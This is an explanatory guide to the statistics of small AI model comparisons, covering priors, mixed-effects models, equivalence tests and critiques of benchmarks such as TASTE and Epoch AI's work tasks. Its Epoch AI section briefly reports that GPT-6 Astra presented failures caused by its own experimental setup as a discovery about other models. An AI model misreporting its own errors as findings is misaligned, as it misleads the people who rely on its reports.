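When n is small, the prior makes a real difference to a Bayesian result. Suppose one analyst uses the uniform prior, equivalent to one earlier win for each model. Another expects the models to be close and uses a prior equivalent to ten earlier wins for each. These are their probabilities that B would win more than half of all such items:

| B's wins | Uniform prior | Prior that expects a close result |
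|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 75% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 89% | 77% |
| 70 out of 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first row applies to a category with one item. An analyst could truthfully report a 75% probability that B is better at event posters, but this figure mostly reflects the assumption that extreme win rates are as plausible as moderate ones. With 100 items, the choice of assumption hardly affects the result.

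If the office has compared earlier versions of A and B on similar work, it could use those results to set a prior for how far apart such models usually are. Bowyer and colleagues accept that an informative prior can give narrower intervals, but warn that the necessary information is usually missing or unreliable. They prefer uniform priors so that the interval depends on the test results. For ten items, it is sensible to report the answer under at least two priors, chosen before the test.

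### Mixed-effects models

Averaging the experts' ratings is simple when every expert rates every item. If some ratings are missing, or the experts rate different items, the averages aren't equally reliable. A mixed-effects model can handle this by using every rating and estimating how much ratings vary across items and experts.

The statistical model needs both random intercepts and random slopes. Random intercepts let items and experts differ in overall level, as when a prompt is hard for both A and B or an expert scores harshly. Random slopes let the difference between A and B vary across items and experts.

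Barr and colleagues found very high rates of false positives when they left out random slopes. They simulated experiments with no true effect, in which 24 participants saw the same 12 items in both conditions. A model with only random intercepts gave a significant effect 44% of the time. With 24 items the rate rose to 50%, so collecting more data made the problem worse. With random slopes for both participants and items, the rate was 6% to 7%, depending on how they calculated the p-value.

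Separate tests across experts and across items are no substitute for a single test that accounts for both. Forster and Dickinson (1976) found in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* that either test alone can exceed its intended false-positive rate at least tenfold in extreme cases. Requiring both tests to be significant doesn't guarantee the intended rate either.

With only three experts, even a correctly specified model can have trouble estimating how much raters vary. Working with differences removes the intercepts and leaves only the item, rater and residual variances to estimate. In the table of thirty differences, each expert's average is exactly 0.60, so the estimated rater variance is slightly negative. The software sets it to zero, usually with a "singular fit" warning, and the model then gives the same standard error as the paired t-test, 0.41. If the software calculates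 the p-value from a normal distribution, it will report 0.15 instead of the t-test's 0.18, only because it ignores how few items there are.

The estimated rater variance can be zero even when experts in general disagree about B. If the true rater variance is 0.1, as in the earlier calculations, and the residual variance is about 0.3, as in these data, three experts judging ten items would produce an estimate of zero about one time in five. Adding the missing rater variance would raise the standard error to 0.45.

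Sometimes the software fails to find a solution until terms are removed from the model. Barr and colleagues found that removing the random intercepts, or their correlations with the random slopes, is much safer than removing the slopes themselves, which are often dropped first. They also advise against dropping a slope just because the data don't show that it is needed, since a small data set may not reveal variation that exists.

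Other methods for grouped data are also unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tested a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten groups of mathematics problems, 53% with two groups of programming tasks, and 0% with one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that adjust for grouping. It says that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%.

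When a test has too few groups to show how much groups vary, Qiu estimates the variation from earlier results. Widening the ordinary intervals to account for it brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for average scores on the mathematics problems. The office could do something similar if it had results from an older comparison with several prompts per category.

An ordinal mixed-effects model has even more parameters to estimate. It would estimate at least eleven from the invented comparison's 60 ratings (three for each of twenty outputs): the six thresholds between ratings, the difference between A and B, and separate intercept and slope variances for items and experts. If no expert ever gave a 1, the model can't locate the threshold between 1 and 2 from the ratings alone. A prior can keep the estimates plausible, but with only three experts, the estimated variances for experts would depend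 largely on that prior.

The results of such models can also be hard to compare with those of simpler ones. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three language models judged whether responses to 141 prompts were safe. For the same judgments, disagreement about particular items made up 44% of the variance in a model of the probabilities and 87% in a mixed model that put them on a logistic scale.

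The smallest experiments Barr and colleagues simulated had 12 items, 24 participants and continuous scores, so their encouraging results for full models may not extend to three experts and a seven-point scale. When all the experts have rated all ten items, averaging their ratings for each item and then running a paired test is easier to check than a full model and loses little.

### What the usual standard error leaves out

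Even a correct test accounts only for the variation that the evaluation contains. Messing studied how much uncertainty this leaves out when language models do the judging. Kaplan reports that the usual standard errors were 40% to 60% too small, so the corrected ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

The usual standard errors measure the spread across items but omit variation from the choice of judge, the wording of the prompt, and interactions such as one judge being strict about one kind of item. Adding items doesn't reduce this missing uncertainty. When Messing simulated evaluations from 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt wording worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the average result across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for a single judge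 and wording.

Some published intervals leave out even more sources of variation. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer tasks, bases its intervals only on repeated runs of the same tasks. These intervals separate four of the sixteen pairs of neighbouring models, but none was clearly separated after Messing allowed for variation across tasks and across the software that runs the models.

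Messing's percentages probably don't apply directly to the office. They come mostly from language model judges, and often from scores for one model at a time, where a judge's severity doesn't cancel out. For the office's three experts, leaving out the rater term lowered the standard error only from 0.43 to 0.39.

The office can find what its standard error leaves out by listing everything that was the same for all ten items. If ten members of staff each worded their own request, the spread between items includes the effect of wording. But if every prompt began with the same paragraph of instructions, and that paragraph suited B, all ten differences would be too high and the standard error wouldn't reflect this. The same problem can arise if all ten items share a panel of experts or model settings. Varying these from item to item takes little effort and brings their effects into the standard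 error.

### Matching the test to the data

| Data and claim | Suitable analysis | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from several experts, one prompt per category, claim about prompts in general | Average the experts within each item, then use a paired t-test or sign-flip test | Rare failures may be missing from the sample |
| The same data, but a few extreme differences should count for less | Signed-rank test on the item averages, chosen in advance | Doesn't estimate the mean difference |
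| Experts only choose the better output | Majority choice for each item, then a sign test and a Wilson interval for the win rate | Ignores how much better an output is |
| Both models pass or fail the same items | Sign test on the items that only one model passes | Few items may remain |
| Several wordings or outputs for each prompt | Average them within each prompt first | n is still the number of prompts |
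| Claim about these ten prompts only | Several outputs per prompt, with a standard error from the variation within prompts | Doesn't apply to other prompts |
| Separate claims about ten categories | Sign test in each category, with Holm's correction | At least nine items in the first category to pass |
| Many items and experts, with missing or uneven ratings | Mixed-effects model with random slopes for items and experts | Unreliable with three experts |
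| One item in a category, claim about that category | No test | The smallest possible p-value is 1 |

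## Interpreting and reporting a small comparison

The paired t-test on the ten items gave a p-value of 0.18 and a 95% interval from −0.33 to 1.53. This result doesn't show that B is better than A on the office's work in general. It also doesn't show that the models are equally good, because the test had low power and the interval includes a 1.5-point lead for B.

The office still has to choose a model, and its best estimate is that B is 0.60 points ahead. If the models cost the same and the office uses neither yet, the result gives it no reason to prefer A. If the office already uses A, it could reasonably ask for better evidence before switching.

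A common mistake is to compare one p-value with another. Suppose the office also tests a third model, C, and B beats it by 1.00 point with the same standard error of 0.41. That difference is significant, with a p-value of about 0.04, while B's lead over A is not. These two results don't show that A is better than C, because A is only 0.40 points ahead of C, which could easily be chance.

### Testing for equivalence

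To show that two models are about equally good, one needs an equivalence test. It starts by assuming that the models differ by at least some margin, and looks for evidence against this:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the smallest difference that would matter. Half a point will do here.
2. Test whether the data rule out a lead for A of half a point or more.
3. Test whether they rule out a lead for B of half a point or more.
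4. Call the models equivalent only if both one-sided p-values are below 0.05.

These are the results for the invented comparison, with a margin of one point for comparison:

| Possibility to rule out | T | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A leads by 0.5 or more | (0.60 + 0.50) / 0.41 = 2.67 | 0.013 |
| B leads by 0.5 or more | (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.41 = 0.24 | 0.59 |
| A leads by 1.0 or more | (0.60 + 1.00) / 0.41 = 3.88 | 0.002 |
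| B leads by 1.0 or more | (0.60 − 1.00) / 0.41 = −0.97 | 0.18 |

The models fail the test at both margins because B could well be ahead by a point or more. Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin gives the same answer more quickly. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. Here it runs from −0.16 to 1.36, so the models would count as equivalent only with a margin above 1.36 points.

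With these ten items, the 90% interval extends 0.76 points in each direction, so it would have been too wide to show equivalence within half a point even if the mean had been exactly zero. If the models really are equal, the office needs about 58 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within half a point, and about 162 for a margin of 0.3 points.

If B is cheaper, the office may only need to know that B isn't much worse than A, which the first row of the table supports. This conclusion doesn't depend on the event poster, since a sign-flip test of the same possibility gives a p-value of 0.004. However, the office should have chosen this claim in advance, and the ten items might not include a rare kind of request on which B does very badly.

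Ties between outputs also need careful interpretation. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students judged each of 60 pairs of research proposals, one by a language model and one derived from a published paper. Eighteen of the 60 pairs tied on how exciting the proposals were. All three judges agreed on only 5% to 12% of pairs, depending on the question. The researchers took this as a sign that the differences can be subtle even for experts.

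But three people who chose at random between win, tie and loss would all agree about 11% of the time. With so little agreement, the proposals may be about equally good, or the judges may have been unable to detect the difference. More judgments of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

### Significant results that are too large

If the office had found a significant difference, it would still have had to doubt how large the difference really was. With a standard error of 0.41, the mean difference has to reach about 0.8 points (1.96 × 0.41) to be significant. If B's true lead is 0.3 points, every significant result in B's favour is therefore at least 2.7 times the true lead.

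Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M error, for magnitude. A significant result that favours the wrong model is a Type S error, for sign. Both can be calculated exactly if we assume normally distributed means and a known standard error of 0.41:

| B's true lead | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant result | Exaggeration | Significant results that favour A |
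|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.97 | 9.7 times | 24% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 1.00 | 3.3 times | 3% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 1.07 | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 68% | 1.22 | 1.2 times | almost none |

The average significant result is close to one point in the first three rows, although the true lead varies sixfold. Readers who see only significant results from tests of this size would think that most models differ by about a point.

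The same thing happens with win rates. With ten items, a sign test is significant only if one model wins at least nine. If B's true win rate is 60%, any significant result in B's favour will put the rate at 90% or 100%, and about 3.5% of significant results will favour A.

Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating these errors from a plausible effect size from outside the study. An office could use the typical gap between earlier versions of the two models.

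### The best of 19 models on TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs. The estimated rate for other researchers was 77%.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety provided the ratings. Four of them rated each group of three proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

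The 92 pairs are not independent, because they come from only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs. A model that misjudges one of those proposals could lose ten pairs, or 11 percentage points, which is more than Fable 5's lead over chance. The Wilson interval for 60%, which assumes independence, runs from 50% to 69%, so the true interval must be wider. Fifty proposals can make at most 25 pairs with no proposal in common, and 25 independent pairs would give an interval of 41% to 77%. This is probably too wide, since overlapping pairs still add some information.

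Fable 5 also has the highest score of many models. Selecting the highest score tends to exaggerate it, for the same reason that selecting significant results exaggerates effects. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The actual scores ranged from 41% to 60%. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so they aren't independent, but these scores are weak evidence that any of the models can do the task.

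Some other evidence favors Fable 5. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. But both formats used the same pairs, so the second increase only partly confirms the first.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers looks better supported. It is 17 points, with an interval of about 4 to 30 points if we treat the two scores as independent samples (the researchers' score is based on 85 pairs). If the overlap between pairs halves the information, the interval becomes −2 to 36, so even this gap may not be significant. The 77% applies only to pairs that passed the filters. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and without any filter for confidence.

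Some of the explanations for the models' errors rest on even fewer pairs. For example, Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question, a gain of only about three pairs. The models' written reasons also support this explanation, as they relied on the question in 42% of those pairs and 5% of the others.

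In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With 92 independent pairs, a model that guesses at random will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. So a score has to be 39% or lower to be clearly below chance, and perhaps 35% or lower once we allow for the overlap. A model that really was below chance would be interesting, because its wrong choices would have to depend on something in the proposals.

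The rerun also doesn't show that the newer models are worse than Fable 5. A model that scores 50% matches the researchers on about nine fewer pairs than Fable 5 does. An exact test would find that difference significant only if the two models gave different answers on at most 17 pairs, and two models that were both guessing would differ on about 46. Testing the same models on new proposals could show whether they are worse, but adding more models to the rerun can't.

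### Epoch AI's work tasks

Epoch AI's tests have fewer items than TASTE, but each item is a complete piece of work. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart don't give the number of graders, and neither do Hong and colleagues in their summary.

The two best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November round with six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

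How much the 17-point gap means depends on the number of tasks and how much the gap varied between them. With 11 tasks, as in October, it would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the gaps was about 25 points or less. With one attempt per task, a single mistake can also change the average a lot. If a model scores 0 instead of 100 on one of 11 tasks, perhaps because it saved a file in the wrong place, its average drops by nine points. Having many requirements per task doesn't help much, because one early mistake can cause a model to miss several of them.

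Complete failure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that fails 11 out of 11 tasks could still succeed on up to 24% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. If six models fail the same 11 tasks, the results still cover only 11 tasks. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. This makes sense if the aim is to track what remains difficult, but the failure rate then describes only the remaining tasks.

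Several of the more specific findings come from a single output or a narrow kind of work:

- In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models. This was one experiment.
- Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic, while an Epoch designer produced a clean one. Hong and colleagues use the example to illustrate a broader finding that models do worse on open-ended tasks. That finding compares two groups of tasks drawn from a total of 11.
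- In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. If both worked on the same data center, their success is evidence about one task rather than two.

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, an automatically scored set of difficult science questions, and plots the average with an error bar. Repeating 11 tasks that people have to grade would take far more work. Repeating only the tasks that support a specific conclusion would take less work and still be an improvement.

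### Comparing a model with itself

The office can find out how large a gap appears when there is no difference between the models at all. It runs B twice on every prompt and compares the two outputs as if they came from different models:

1. Decide which of B's outputs will count in the comparison with A. The first is the obvious choice.
2. Give the experts all three outputs for each prompt, in random order and without labels, and don't tell them that two share a source.
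3. Subtract the ratings of B's second output from the ratings of its first, and average over the experts for each item.
4. Show these ten differences next to the ten differences between A and B.

This raises the number of ratings from 60 to 90. With the variances assumed earlier, the self-comparison's mean would have a standard error of at most 0.32. A gap of 0.60 or more in either direction would then occur in up to 6% of self-comparisons, so B's lead over A would be a little larger than the usual gap in a self-comparison.

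The ratings of individual items can be more informative than the mean. If the experts rated B's two event posters three points apart, the four-point gap between A and B would be much weaker evidence of a difference between the models. If they rated the two posters nearly the same, the gap could still come from an unusually bad run by A.

A self-comparison can also reveal order effects. If the output that experts see first usually gets the higher rating, the order is influencing them. Language models used as judges have this problem too. In TASTE, reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.

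The office can also run the opposite control by including a few outputs that someone has deliberately made worse, such as a memo with the wrong client's name. If the experts don't rate these lower, a small gap between A and B is no evidence that the models are similar. Neither control can show whether the prompts favour B, because both of B's outputs would benefit equally.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the analysis and judge how far the claim extends. For the invented comparison, that takes about a page:

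| What to report | In the invented comparison |
|---|---|
| The claim, and when it was written | B's first output gets a higher average rating on the office's ten kinds of work; written before the test |
| How the items were chosen | One request of each kind, drawn at random from January to June, without confidential client data |
| Every item's result | The ten differences, with each expert's ratings, the prompts and the outputs |
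| Outputs per item | One from each model, plus a second from B as a control |
| Models and settings | Exact versions, dates, temperature, tools and any shared instructions |
| Raters | Three, with their fields, years of experience, time per rating and whether they knew the source |
| The test | Paired t-test on ten item averages, chosen in advance |
| The interval | −0.33 to 1.53, at 95% confidence |
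| The smallest detectable difference | About 1.3 points, for 80% power |
| Exclusions and retries | Every one, with the reason |

Settings belong on the list because they can change a score substantially. In 2024 the reported accuracy of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond was 65%, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that different settings caused the gap, and complained that people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or temperature.

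Error bars also need a label saying what interval they show. Epoch AI's show one standard error in each direction, a confidence level of about 68%. A reader who takes them for 95% intervals may infer differences that the data don't support.

Readers can better judge an expert rating if they know how long the expert spent on it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. This matches the paper's schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals. Ten minutes may be enough to spot a bad proposal, but the researchers might have changed their minds about others after an hour.

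A weak write-up of the invented comparison could use only correct numbers:

> In a blind evaluation across ten professional domains, B beat A on 70% of tasks. Experts made 30 head-to-head judgments and significantly preferred B (p = 0.02). B was far better at event posters, while A remains the better choice for floor plans.

The p-value treats three ratings of one item as independent, and each "domain" is a single request. A reader has no way to find this out, or to see how much the poster contributed. A sound version is longer but not much harder to read:

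> We compared A and B on ten requests, one drawn at random from each of our ten kinds of work. We used each model's first output, and three experts rated the outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which model made them. B's average rating was 0.60 points higher (95% interval −0.33 to 1.53, paired t-test on ten items, p = 0.18). A test of this size can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 points, so we don't know which model is better on our work in general, and we haven't shown that they are equally good. Two thirds of B's total lead came from one event poster. Without it, the average lead was 0.22 points. We are rerunning that request and adding two more posters. The table gives all ten results, but one request per kind of work is too few to recommend a model for any particular kind.

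### Publishing small studies

A test with ten items can be worth publishing even if it can't rank the models, because one output is enough to show that something can happen. For example, anyone planning to let a model run experiments will benefit from knowing that GPT-6 Astra once mistook its own setup error for a finding, no matter how often such mistakes happen.

Small studies can also judge results by whether someone would want to use them, which large studies rarely manage. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to automate some of Ho's own work in February 2026. A task counted as complete only if Ho would want to use the result. In one task, ChatGPT Atlas moved part of an article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack but handled the footnotes badly. A reader who needs to move articles learns more from that detail than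 from an average score.

The main objection is that readers will rank the models anyway, as they already do with much less evidence. The programmer Simon Willison compares models by their drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, and found a grid of pelicans from GPT-6 Astra and three older models "surprisingly useful". The grid had drawings at several levels of reasoning, and Willison thought even Astra's weaker ones looked better than the best from GPT-5.6 Sol. The grid is fairly good evidence of how well these models draw pelicans, but someone choosing a model for legal memos could easily read more into it.

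A warning at the end of a report probably won't prevent this, because people share the chart without the warning. A case study can do more by leaving out the chart of average scores, naming the actual requests in its headings, and putting the interval in the same sentence as the mean. It can also publish the outputs, so that readers argue about the two posters instead of a four-point gap.

Keeping small studies private would do little to stop people from ranking models, since they could still use the pelicans, and it would deprive other testers of results they could combine with their own. But a study is better left unpublished until it has more items if its only finding is that one model's average was slightly higher on ten prompts, with no outputs or explanation to learn from. Readers could only use it to rank the models.
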